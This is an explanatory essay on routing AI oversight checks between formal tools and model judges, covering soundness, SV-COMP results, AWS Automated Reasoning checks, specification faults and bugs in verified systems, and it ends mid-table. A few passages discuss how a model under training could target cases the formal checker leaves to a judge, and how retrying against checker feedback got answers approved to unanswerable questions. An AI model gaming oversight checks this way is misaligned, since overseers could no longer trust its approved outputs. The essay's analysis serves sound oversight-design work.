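# Routing oversight work between formal checkers and model judges

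## What formal checkers and model judges can each establish

An oversight pipeline is a series of automatic checks that an AI system's work must pass before people rely on it. Some checks can be formal tools, which are programs that test an exactly stated property by fixed rules. Others can be AI models acting as judges. Suppose an AI model has written a calendar program for a clinic's front desk, and the clinic has two requirements. The program must never write outside an array (a numbered row of memory slots), because a stray write can corrupt other data or give an attacker a way in. It must also be pleasant to use. A formal tool may settle the first requirement for every possible input. Its specification, the formal statement of the property it checks, fits on one line: whenever the program writes to slot i of an array, i is at least 0 and less than the array's length. No one has a comparable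 specification for "pleasant to use", so the clinic has to ask people or a model judge about the second requirement.

### Soundness and its direction

A checker is sound if it never declares a false statement true, and complete if it declares every true statement true. *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View* (Monniaux, 2022) describes how a tool can be sound but incomplete. In one example, an index i starts at 0, climbs to 42, returns to 0 and repeats this forever. The statement to prove is that i stays below 1000, which is true. A textbook tool tracks the range of values that i can take. It computes 0 to 0, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2, and then, to avoid a very long series of steps, jumps to "0 or more, without limit". That range contains every value of i, so the tool has made no mistake, but it also contains 1000, so the proof fails. Oddly, the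 proof succeeds if the programmer gives the tool the less exact information that i starts somewhere between 0 and 42, because that range never needs to grow.

Other checks are conclusive only when they reject an answer. Monniaux mentions "casting out nines", a method schoolchildren once used to check their arithmetic. The child replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeats this until one digit is left, counts 9 as 0, and redoes the calculation with the reduced numbers. For 123 × 456, both numbers reduce to 6. Their product, 36, reduces to 0, and so does the right answer, 56,088. An answer of 56,098 reduces to 1, which proves it wrong, but 56,808, which has two digits swapped, reduces to 0 and passes the check.

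A test run in which a calendar program writes outside an array proves that the bug exists, but a million clean runs prove little about untested inputs. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist who moved from formal methods to randomised testing, quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark to this effect. A formal proof, by contrast, can establish that no input causes such a write. A failed attempt at a proof is inconclusive, because the program may be faulty or the tool may be too weak.

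The word "sound" obscures this difference because it has several meanings. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, traces it to mathematical logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments. In bug detection, it came to mean that a tool finds every error of some class. According to a 2016 talk at SPLASH, a conference on programming and software, "sound" typically means something close to the reverse for tools that run the program, namely that they warn only of true bugs. A sound checker is therefore best understood as a tool with one verdict that people can rely on, given its stated assumptions, and the label is of little use without specifying which verdict.

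### Why "unknown" is unavoidable

Better engineering can reduce the number of failed proofs but cannot bring it to zero. In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Suppose, for example, that a tool could always decide correctly whether a program ever writes outside an array. Given any program P, we could build a second program that runs P inside a simulator where stray writes cannot happen and then, if P finishes, deliberately writes outside an array. The second program writes outside an array exactly when P finishes. The tool could therefore decide, for any program, whether it finishes or runs for ever, which Alan Turing had already shown no algorithm can do.

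Monniaux (2007), in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, states that no verification method can be sound, automatic, complete and certain to terminate all at once, unless the program's memory is finite. Real memory is finite, so a tool could in principle examine every state. But a single kilobyte has 2^8192 possible states, a number with 2,467 digits, and Donaldson notes that the count typically grows exponentially with the number of a system's components. It is more practical to simplify the program first. Monniaux and colleagues built an exact analysis of processor caches by ignoring the data that the program handles. The answers are exact only for the simplified program. If two successive branches depend on the same yes-or-no flag, the analysis also includes runs in which the flag changes in between, which never happens in the real program.

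Most automatic tools therefore give up completeness, so some checks end in the outcome "unknown", in which the checker reaches no usable verdict. This can come from a timeout, from imprecision (as with the index above) or from a claim that the tool's language cannot express. Tools do not always label the outcome clearly. Donaldson helped to build GPUVerify, a tool that proves the absence of data races, which are bugs in which two threads of a program make conflicting accesses to the same memory. When GPUVerify could not find a proof, it reported a possible race, and at first glance the report looked just like one for a real race. Donaldson also reports that merely renaming variables or reordering statements can make a previously successful proof time out.

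The annual Competition on Software Verification deducts far more points for wrong answers than it awards for correct ones. *Software Verification and Witness Validation* (Beyer, 2024) sets out the scoring rules. A tool earns 2 points for a correct proof, 1 for a correctly found bug and 0 for "unknown", and it loses 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. If a tool is right with probability p, reporting "safe" gains points on average only if 2p > 32(1 − p), which means p must exceed 32/34, or about 94%. The threshold for reporting a bug is the same, 16/17. Below that threshold, a tool scores better on average by reporting "unknown".

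*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives a sense of how much formal checkers leave unresolved. The competition included 36,402 tasks in C, and each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per task. CPAchecker, which came second overall in the C ranking, took 71% of the available points for memory safety, the category that includes stray writes. On code from real software systems, such as device drivers, it took 21%, and the winner in that category, Mopsa, took 38%. Because proofs earn double points and mistakes carry heavy penalties, these percentages don't measure coverage, the share of cases on which a checker gives a verdict that people can rely on. Still, a tool will probably do worse on production code than its memory-safety benchmark results suggest.

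### How much each tool guarantees

Pipelines use many tools called "formal", and their verdicts vary considerably in strength. The table lists the tools from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

| Tool | The verdict to rely on | What any other outcome means |
|---|---|---|
| Proof kernel | "Accepted": the stated theorem follows from the axioms | This proof is faulty, though the theorem may be true |
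| Abstract interpreter | "No alarm": the error cannot occur, as far as the tool models the language | The error may or may not occur |
| Constraint solver | "Satisfiable": anyone can check the solution. "Unsatisfiable": only as good as the solver's code | A timeout leaves the question open |
| Rule-based answer matcher | "Match": the answer equals a stored one under the matching rules | The answer may be wrong, or right in an unusual form |
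| Curated database | "Found": an editor entered the same fact | The claim may be false, too recent or merely missing |
| Heuristic static analyser | None | Warnings and silence are both hints |

A proof kernel is the small program at the core of a proof assistant such as Lean, and it checks every step of a proof. Donaldson points out that this makes the origin of a proof irrelevant. If an AI model proposes a hundred bad proofs, a working kernel rejects them all, and only some computing time is wasted. But the kernel cannot catch a mistake in the theorem itself. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) would therefore have the machine check the answer and a human check the question, and regards a valid proof of the wrong statement as worse than no proof. Miranda also thinks that most of what people care about, including love, could in principle be stated mathematically. If that is right,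 the clinic's "pleasant" might one day become a specification, but somebody would still have to decide whether the formula captured what the clinic meant.

An abstract interpreter examines a program without running it and, as in the index example, computes a range or other outer limit for everything the program could do. This guarantee is strong in theory, but *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in the field, reports that its authors knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs that did not make deliberately unsound choices. Such a tool might assume, for instance, that a JavaScript command which runs freshly generated code does nothing. The manifesto defends this practice because full soundness would make the tools too slow or too imprecise, and because many uses, such as code completion or general bug-hunting, can tolerate the gaps. That defence is fair for those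 uses, but it does not extend to a pipeline that skips all further checks whenever the tool raises no alarm, because nothing else in the pipeline would catch what the tool misses.

A constraint solver takes a list of conditions and searches for values that satisfy them all. To check the calendar, an engineer writes conditions that describe a run with a stray write. "Satisfiable" means that such a run exists, and the solver supplies it. "Unsatisfiable" means that there is none, which is the answer the clinic hopes for. The first answer is easy to check by putting the values back into the conditions, but the second is not. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026), a contest between solvers, guarantees only the "satisfiable" answers. It warns that an "unsatisfiable" answer may be wrong without anyone noticing, unless another solver finds a solution.

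The last three tools in the table are "formal" only in a loose sense. They apply fixed rules and give the same result each time, but no theorem guarantees that the result is correct. An answer matcher compares a final answer with a reference answer and does not check the reasoning that led to it. A database is only as reliable as the people who edit it. A heuristic analyser may follow a loop for only a few iterations, which *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018) gives as an example of trading soundness for speed and fewer false alarms.

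### The model judge

A model judge is an AI model that the pipeline uses to decide whether an output, claim or warning is correct or acceptable. It takes the requirement in ordinary words, so it needs no formal specification and can be asked about almost anything. The clinic can ask it whether the calendar is pleasant to use and whether the error messages make sense. The clinic can also ask whether the program ever writes outside an array, but the judge will answer without proof. Neither verdict is guaranteed to be correct, since the judge can accept a bad program, which gives the clinic false assurance, or reject a good one. It can also give different verdicts on the same case at different times, or reach the right verdict from false premises.

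The last two faults show up clearly in RubberDuckBench, a benchmark that Elizabeth Dinella presented at an October 2025 seminar and that *Sound Static Program Analysis in Modern Software Engineering* (Ferrara, Hadarean and colleagues) summarises. Models answer questions about code, drawn from real discussions between programmers, and their answers are graded against detailed rubrics. Of 20 models, the best three scored between 67% and 70%, mostly through partial credit. Even the best models answered at most two questions completely correctly in every trial, and on average 58% of responses contained false statements. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and answering questions is not quite the same task as judging, so the figures are a poor guide to a current judge's error rate but better evidence of the kinds of error to look for.

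Models have become very good at formal proof, where Donaldson saw a step change in late 2025. There is still reason to distrust a model acting as a judge, because a kernel checks a model's proof but nothing checks a judge's verdict unless the designer arranges for it.

### Counting the errors

A judge has no guarantee, so designers have to measure its performance, usually by precision and recall. Precision is the share of acceptances that are right, and recall is the share of acceptable items that the checker or judge accepts. *Towards security defect prediction with AI* looks for bugs instead, so its recall is the share of bugs caught, and a sound analysis has perfect recall. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are safe, and the checker is sound when it reports "safe", meaning it never reports any of the 40 unsafe programs as safe.

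| | Sound checker | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programs accepted | 30 | 54 |
| Safe programs not accepted | 30 | 6 |
| Unsafe programs accepted | 0 | 9 |
| Unsafe programs not accepted | 40 | 31 |
| Precision | 30/30 = 100% | 54/63 = 86% |
| Recall | 30/60 = 50% | 54/60 = 90% |

The checker's coverage is 30%. The other 70 programs make up the fallback region, the cases the checker does not settle and passes to the judge. Of these, 40 are unsafe, or 57%, compared with 40% in the full batch. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it will accept 27 of the 30 remaining safe programs and 9 of the 40 unsafe ones, and its precision will fall to 75%. The pipeline as a whole will then accept 57 of the 60 safe programs, more than the judge alone would, but it will also accept the same 9 unsafe ones. A checker that can only certify safety does not by itself stop bad programs. To stop more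 of them, the pipeline needs a tool whose rejections are reliable, a better judge, or a rule that "unknown" counts as a refusal.

A designer who has both a formal checker and a model judge therefore has three questions to answer. The first is whether the pipeline should defer to the checker wherever it applies, even though a specification can miss what people meant. The second is which should prevail when the judge reviews the same case and disagrees. The third is whether the cases left to the judge become the attack surface, the part of the system through which an outsider or a model under training can get a bad output past the checks, since either has little reason to target cases that a sound checker settles.

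## Deciding whether a formal tool applies to a requirement

A pipeline can rely on a checker only after someone has turned the requirement into a specification. This step, called formalisation, is hard to do and hard to check, and researchers disagree about how many requirements will ever be formalised.

### The dispute over what people can state formally

Miranda wants machines to check proofs and people to check the statements being proved, and is optimistic because a theorem is usually far shorter than its proof. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fills hundreds of pages that few people can follow, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. A person only has to confirm that the Lean version of that line has the same meaning. Miranda thinks that people will need this division of labour because AI models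 write arguments faster than experts can read them, and that OpenAI's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry in May 2026 made the need more urgent.

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing Python programs on random inputs, likes formal methods but thinks their advocates promise too much. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds discusses a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. Nobody knows how to write "safe for humans" as a specification. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that the function of about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and adds that a proof would need quantum chemistry far beyond the state of the art.

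The talk also criticises "guaranteed safe AI", a research programme that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their design has a world model (a description of how the AI system's surroundings behave), a safety specification, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, now has the more concrete goal of having fleets of AI agents model and verify critical software and the physical systems it controls.

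Miranda and Hatfield-Dodds mostly have different requirements in mind. Mathematicians have given the words in a theorem exact meanings, but biologists have not done so for "safe". Many requirements that reach an oversight pipeline fall between these two cases because they are rules an institution has written for itself, such as who gets a refund or when a hospital must admit a patient.

Formal tools do very well when such rules are already exact. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tested several methods on 832 small sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property. One property is that a patient's unmet social need must stay on the record through later visits until someone resolves it. A brute-force search of every possible input or reachable state established that 612 of the rule sets violated their property. The constraint solver Z3 and GPT-5.5, acting as a model judge,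 both judged all 832 correctly, but Z3 took about 3 milliseconds per rule set and GPT-5.5 took about 6 seconds. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made 17 errors, all on deliberately hard cases. A thousand random tests per rule set missed 43 of the violations. Three physicians reviewed 30 of the rule sets and caught 16 of the 20 violations in that sample by majority vote.

A strong judge can therefore match a solver's accuracy, at least on small, cleanly written rules. The solver's verdict is still better evidence because it covers every possible input, while the judge's accuracy was measured only on the test cases. Solvers also need to be used carefully. For a while, the study's own program reported timeouts as "safe".

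The researchers also encoded three published medical guidelines. One requires urgent treatment in pregnancy if systolic blood pressure reaches 160 or diastolic pressure reaches 110. When the researchers replaced "or" with "and", the solver produced an example of a patient whom the faulty rules would leave untreated. The solver caught the error only because the separately stated safety property was correct. If the property had contained the same error, the solver would have certified the faulty rules.

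### How Automated Reasoning checks work

Most institutions write their rules in ordinary prose. Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a service that Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells to companies with chatbots, translates both the rules and the chatbot's answers into logic. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and their example is a park's price list:

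- Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get 40% off, but any discount brings a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits worth $1 each, which they buy in packs of five for $3. Anyone who uses credits gets at most 25% off.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A visitor over 65 has $35.40 and asks whether that is enough to get in during the low season. The chatbot says it is not.

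ARc first uses a language model to translate the policy, one passage at a time, into variables and rules in SMT-LIB, a standard language for constraint solvers. For the park, one variable records whether it is the low season, and one rule sets the low-season admission fee at 0.75 times the base fee. ARc then merges variables from different passages if they seem to mean the same thing. Every variable has a plain-language description, which helps later translators match the words of an answer to the right variable. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, these descriptions are the most important factor in accurate translation.

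People who know the policy can then vet the rules, although this step is optional. Software points out unused variables and contradictory rules. Reviewers can read the rules in English sentences generated from templates, so that no language model can garble them, and can run test questions with known answers. In a case study of Ryanair's refund policy, vetting exposed a contradiction between two rules. One denied a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and the other granted a refund to anyone the airline had denied boarding. A human reader would take the second as an exception to the first, but the translation did not encode it as one.

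Once the rules are in place, ARc can check answers. Three language models separately translate each answer into premises (the visitor is over 65, it is the low season, the budget is $35.40) and a conclusion (the visitor cannot enter). A solver compares the translations by meaning rather than wording. Each translation's confidence score is the share of the three models whose translations imply it, and by default ARc continues only if all three translations imply it. The solver then tests the conclusion against the policy, and ARc reports one of seven findings. The examples below are illustrative.

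| Finding | When ARc reports it | Example for the park |
|---|---|---|
| Too complex | The text is too long to process | An answer with hundreds of linked claims |
| Translation ambiguous | Too few of the translations agree | "They pay less", where "they" could be two groups |
| No translations | The policy has no variables for the claim | "Dogs are welcome" |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | "Since regular admission is $40, ..." |
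| Invalid | The policy and premises rule the conclusion out | "In the low season, the basic fee is $50" |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the policy and premises | "In the low season, the basic fee is $37.50" |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | "$35.40 is not enough" |

"Valid" is the only finding that approves an answer. The first three are forms of "unknown", because ARc doesn't test the claim in those cases.

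The chatbot's answer is only "satisfiable" because the total depends on whether the visitor buys credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $9 on credits + $23.125 = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

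Credits raise the fee but lower the cost of the visit, bringing it six cents under budget. An and colleagues tried two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, as judges. Both wrongly labeled the chatbot's answer valid, on the assumption that credits could not help because they reduce the discount.

ARc's finding is correct but a little odd. Most visitors would call the chatbot's answer wrong, since there is a way to get in. But ARc's logic has no quantifiers (symbols for "there is some" and "for every"), so the conclusion can't express that there is some way to pay. The solver treats the number of credits as unknown and reports that the answer depends on it. This does no harm here, because ARc doesn't approve the answer either way.

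### What an approval is worth

An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers to questions about written policies, of which 377 were valid. They ran each answer three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the rules for this test. The table compares the default setting, in which three translators must agree, with a single translator and with a single model judge. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, which means it reasons at length before it answers.

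| | ARc, three translators | ARc, one translator | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers approved | 169 | 317 | 622 |
| Other answers approved | 10 | 27 | 49 |
| Other answers refused | 548 | 531 | 509 |
| Valid answers not approved | 962 | 814 | 509 |
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 98.4% | 97.1% |
| Precision | 94.4% | 92.2% | 92.7% |
| Recall | 14.9% | 28.0% | 55.0% |

With three translators, ARc's precision is 169/(169 + 10), or 94.4%, and its recall is 169/(169 + 962), or 14.9%. An and colleagues put most weight on a third figure, which they call soundness. They calculate it as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%. This measured rate has little to do with soundness in logic. A tool that refused every answer would score 100%, and one that approved every answer would still score 67%, because two-thirds of the test answers were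 valid. An and colleagues acknowledge that a tool can raise its score by abstaining, so they also report recall. They defend the measure by arguing that a company with thousands of chats a day wants to know how likely any one chat is to end in a wrong approval.

The company can reasonably ask that, but a customer who has received an approved answer needs to know the precision, the share of approvals that are correct. ARc and the judge are close on this measure: about 5.6% of ARc's approvals were wrong, against 7.3% of the judge's. ARc made only ten wrong approvals, so the difference could easily be chance. The judge approved almost four times as many valid answers. Requiring three translators to agree removed a net 17 wrong approvals, but also 148 right ones.

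AWS's advertising doesn't clearly distinguish these measures. AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) and repeats the 99% in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). In An and colleagues' test, what they call "soundness" was near 99%, but accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was about 42%. ARc approved only 15% of the correct responses.

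Two other results are better for ARc. The first is that vetting the rules, which took several hours, raised recall from 25% to 45.5% on 62 test cases for the Ryanair policy and cut wrong approvals from two to none. But the vetted rules produced only 20 approvals, and 20 correct approvals in a row would not be surprising even if one in ten were wrong in the long run. The reviewers had also used about two-thirds of the test cases while revising the rules.

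For the second result, An and colleagues let a language model revise each rejected answer up to ten times, using the checker's feedback. The test included 14 questions that the source documents do not answer, so a checker should approve no answer to them. ARc eventually approved an answer to one of these questions, a panel of three model judges to nine, and a single judge, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to all 14. If an AI system can retry until an answer passes, ARc's strictness may be much more valuable than it appears from the single-attempt figures.

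The main limitation for a pipeline is coverage. ARc approved 179 of the 1,689 answers, or 11%. The other 89% would go to a judge or a person unless the designer also treats "invalid" as final. The table does not show how reliable the "invalid" findings are.

### Why a correct solver can miss a wrong translation

ARc can wrongly approve an answer even when its solver works perfectly. In the park's price list, the tax applies to "the final expense", which An and colleagues take to mean the money the visitor spends. Someone else could take it to mean the admission fee, which is $38.125 for a visitor who uses credits. The tax would then be $3.81, the visit would cost $35.94 with credits and $35.75 without, and the visitor could not get in either way. The solver's result for the chatbot's answer would change from "satisfiable" to "valid". Both results would be correct, because the solver only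 works out what follows from the rules it receives.

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score based only on a solver's answer can do no better than chance at telling a right translation from a wrong one when the solver gives the same answer for both. For example, a translator might write "greater than" where the text means "less than", and the solver might answer "satisfiable" for both versions. Both would then get the same score. The result does not apply to methods that also read the original text.

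Proof kernels have the same limitation. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) reaches a maximum. The correct statement is that there is some point in the set where the function is at least as large as at every other point. If a translator swaps the order of "there is some" and "every", the statement becomes "for every point, there is some point where the function is at least as large". That is true of any function, since the second point can be the same as the first. Lean would accept a proof of this trivial statement, and people might then cite it as if it were the real theorem.

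A useless program can satisfy a weak specification. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that its output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification.

### Errors in specifications that people wrote

Miranda's remedy is to have a person check the statement. That may be enough for a single theorem, but a policy is much longer. ARc turned one 274-page document into 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables, and reading all of those takes much more work than comparing two versions of Fermat's one-line theorem.

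People also make mistakes in short specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems. Each problem has an English description and a human-written Lean specification. The agents found faults in 80 of the 161 specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings.

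In 48 of the 80, the author had made a mistake in the Lean notation. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was to write "and" where the meaning was "if ... then". For example, "if n is positive, the list has n items" might become "n is positive and the list has n items", which no program can satisfy when n is zero. In another 12, missing brackets made Lean group the conditions wrongly. In a further 21 specifications, the author had misread the English description. Some descriptions were ambiguous. One asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves unclear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. In 13 problems, the specification was sound, but the English also supported another reasonable reading.

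Writing a program and proving it correct did not reliably expose these faults. The agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 produced proved programs for 34 of the 81 faulty problems (the 80, plus one with a faulty helper definition). Those proofs are valid, but they prove something other than what the problem required. Comparing specifications worked better, and most of the faults came to light when an agent wrote its own specification from the English and failed to prove it equivalent to the official one.

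In the audit, people wrote the questions and AI agents found the mistakes in them, which complicates the idea that machines should check answers while people check questions. Across several attempts, the best agent also produced a defensible specification for 98.8% of the problems, although the agents mostly judged this themselves, with Sosso and colleagues inspecting the results. On small problems like these, a person checking a specification should probably have a model's help.

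### Ways to check a translation

The simplest check is to translate the requirement several times and see whether the results agree. It fails when the translations share a mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked a model 30 times to formalise the task of finding the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returning −1 if there is no such position. The most common version, which appeared 8 times, was wrong because it allowed −1 for every list. The correct version appeared only 5 times, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one.

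Dai and colleagues' remedy is to have the model formalise the task in two specially built languages, whose structures differ so much that the model can't translate a formula from one to the other just by swapping symbols. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% and 42.9% over the best alternative. ARc requires all three of its translators to agree, which is stricter than a vote, but a misreading that all three share would still pass.

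Another approach is to translate the specification back into English. In claimcheck, one model describes what the specification guarantees without seeing the original requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to see sorting in whatever specification comes next. A second model then compares the description with the requirement. Amster and colleagues tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages, scoring each method by averaging its success rates on faithful and unfaithful pairs. claimcheck scored 88% to 93%, against 80% to 84% for a single model that saw both texts at once. In a related test, the advantage shrank as the judge improved, and with the strongest judge, back-translation did no better than a single model given the same list of things to look for. Blind back-translation may therefore matter less as models get better.

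Singh and colleagues instead trained a model to score translations, using a solver to check whether each training translation was logically equivalent to a reference version. The trained model sees only the problem and the translation. On 950 translations, 260 of them wrong, it had a 96% chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct translation above a randomly chosen wrong one. The figure was 86% for agreement among five attempts and 50%, the same as guessing, for the solver's answer alone.

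This method learns to match the reference, which may not capture what the requirement's author meant. The CLEVER audit showed that references can't be assumed to be right. Singh and colleagues also asked a panel of three models which translations captured the intent of the text, using a sample weighted towards difficult cases. Measured against the panel's answers, the trained model's figure fell to 68% and an ordinary model judge reached 78%, though the sample was too small to be sure that the judge was better.

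### A test for applicability

Before routing a requirement to a formal tool, a designer can ask whether someone can state it in the tool's language, whether independent translations of it agree, and whether someone has checked the statement. Suppose the clinic from the earlier example adds a rule that its calendar program must never double-book a doctor.

The rule that no two appointments with the same doctor may overlap can be stated formally, because it needs only a doctor, a start time and an end time for each appointment. A formula has no meaning until someone defines its terms, which is why *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) argues that every formalisation is relative to a vocabulary, its intended meanings and a set of background assumptions. "See urgent patients first" cannot be formalised until the clinic defines "urgent", and "pleasant to use"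 cannot be formalised at all for now.

Independent translations of the double-booking rule might well disagree about whether an appointment ending at 10:00 overlaps with one starting at 10:00. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) notes a similar ambiguity in the word "positive", which some people take to include zero. Such disagreements are useful because a solver can produce a case on which the two versions differ, here a pair of back-to-back appointments, and the clinic's manager can decide in seconds whether the rule allows it. The translators should differ in more than their random seeds, since repeated attempts by one model can share an error.

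Someone who knows what the clinic wants should then read the final statement, preferably next to a blind back-translation, and look for useless programs that would satisfy it. For example, a program that never books anyone would satisfy a rule against double-booking doctors, so the clinic also needs a rule that every request the program confirms appears in the calendar. A requirement that fails any of the three tests belongs in the fallback region, but the clinic can often split it first. For example, once a nurse has marked which patients are urgent, a solver can check that the program books them first, and only the nurse's decision needs a judge or a second opinion.

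## What a proof leaves unchecked in verified software

Even if the clinic has stated its double-booking rule well and a tool has proved that the booking code obeys it, the program can still fail, and a pipeline's designer needs to know where. Errors in the code that the proof covers would make the checker's verdict less reliable than it seems, while errors elsewhere would leave the verdict intact but mean that the rest of the program needs other checks. Since 2011, researchers have searched several pieces of verified software for bugs, and almost all the bugs they found were outside what the proofs covered.

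### Two studies of verified systems

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a faulty one can silently produce code that computes the wrong result. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if two compilers' versions print different results, at least one compiler has a bug. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers.

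Csmith found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong results, all in the front end, which reads the C source and had no proof at the time. One made a program treat −1 as larger than 1. Two further bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside one instruction. CompCert therefore produced invalid instructions, but the assembler rejected them.

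Csmith found bugs in the optimising middle part of every other compiler tested but none in CompCert's, despite about six years of processor time. This result is fairly informative because Yang and colleagues had tuned Csmith to find bugs of this kind. But the random programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, recursion or dynamic memory, so the test could not expose faults in how CompCert handles them. CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to some of the front-end steps that had gone wrong.

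Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and its developers had proved that the protocol, the rules the servers follow to coordinate, keeps the copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, none in the protocols.

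Eleven of the bugs involved the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer assumed that one read from the network would return a complete request, and the server crashed when it received only part of one. The shim layer also erased the old snapshot of the server's data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data.

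Another two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request exactly once. The server did so anyway, but it still passed verification after the researchers changed seven lines to disable that feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correctness did not include that requirement.

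The last three were in the verification tools. For instance, if the underlying prover crashed, IronFleet's build tool could report that a program had passed, even if the program asserted something plainly false.

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, compared with 12 among 555 bug reports from four unverified systems in practical use. They warn against comparing the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users to report them. They explain the lack of protocol bugs by noting that one mistake is enough to cause a failure in ordinary code, while a mistake in proved code survives only if a second mistake, in the specification or the checker, happens to hide it.

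In a mailing-list reply titled *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the fair comparison is with systems checked by other techniques at the same cost. He is right that the study cannot show whether proof is the best use of a team's time, but this does not affect its finding about where the bugs were.

### The lean-zip experiment

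A more recent test used AI on both sides. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote and proved lean-zip, a version in Lean of the compression library zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes what happened when another agent attacked it. One of lean-zip's main theorems covers every file smaller than a gigabyte (2³⁰ bytes) and every compression level:

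decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The theorem proves less than "lean-zip is correct". It covers only files that lean-zip compressed itself, which excludes damaged or malicious downloads. On its own, it would also hold for a program that copied files unchanged instead of compressing them.

Before the test, the post's author removed the theorems and documentation, fearing that the agent would give up early if it knew the code had been proved. The author also removed the links to the original C library, so that only Lean code remained. The agent, a Claude model, relied mainly on fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. It ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours against six parts of the library, using tools that detect invalid memory use. It also wrote 48 test files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities.

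In 105,823,818 runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. It did find two bugs:

- The Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on, could reserve too little memory for an array and then write past its end. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.
- The parser that reads ZIP archives could try to reserve more memory than the computer had, which crashed the program. Someone could use this to put a service out of action. None of lean-zip's theorems covered the parser.

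The clean result for lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it is probably better evidence for the Lean language than for the theorem that decompression reverses compression. The agent looked mostly for crashes and memory errors, and it credited Lean's type system in its report with ruling out whole classes of them. A Lean program can have that protection without a proof of the theorem.

The post also shows how easily people lose track of what a proof covers. It first describes the code under test as "purely the verified code", although that code included the unverified parser. A pipeline that labeled the whole project "verified" would make the same mistake.

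### Four gaps

These bugs fall into four groups. The first is bugs in code that nobody proved correct. The other three are bugs in the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof's guarantee to hold: the specification, the software that runs the program, and the checker.

| Where the bugs were | CompCert | Three distributed systems | lean-zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code without a proof | 6 | 9 | 1 |
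| Missing or wrong specification | 2 | 2 | 0 |
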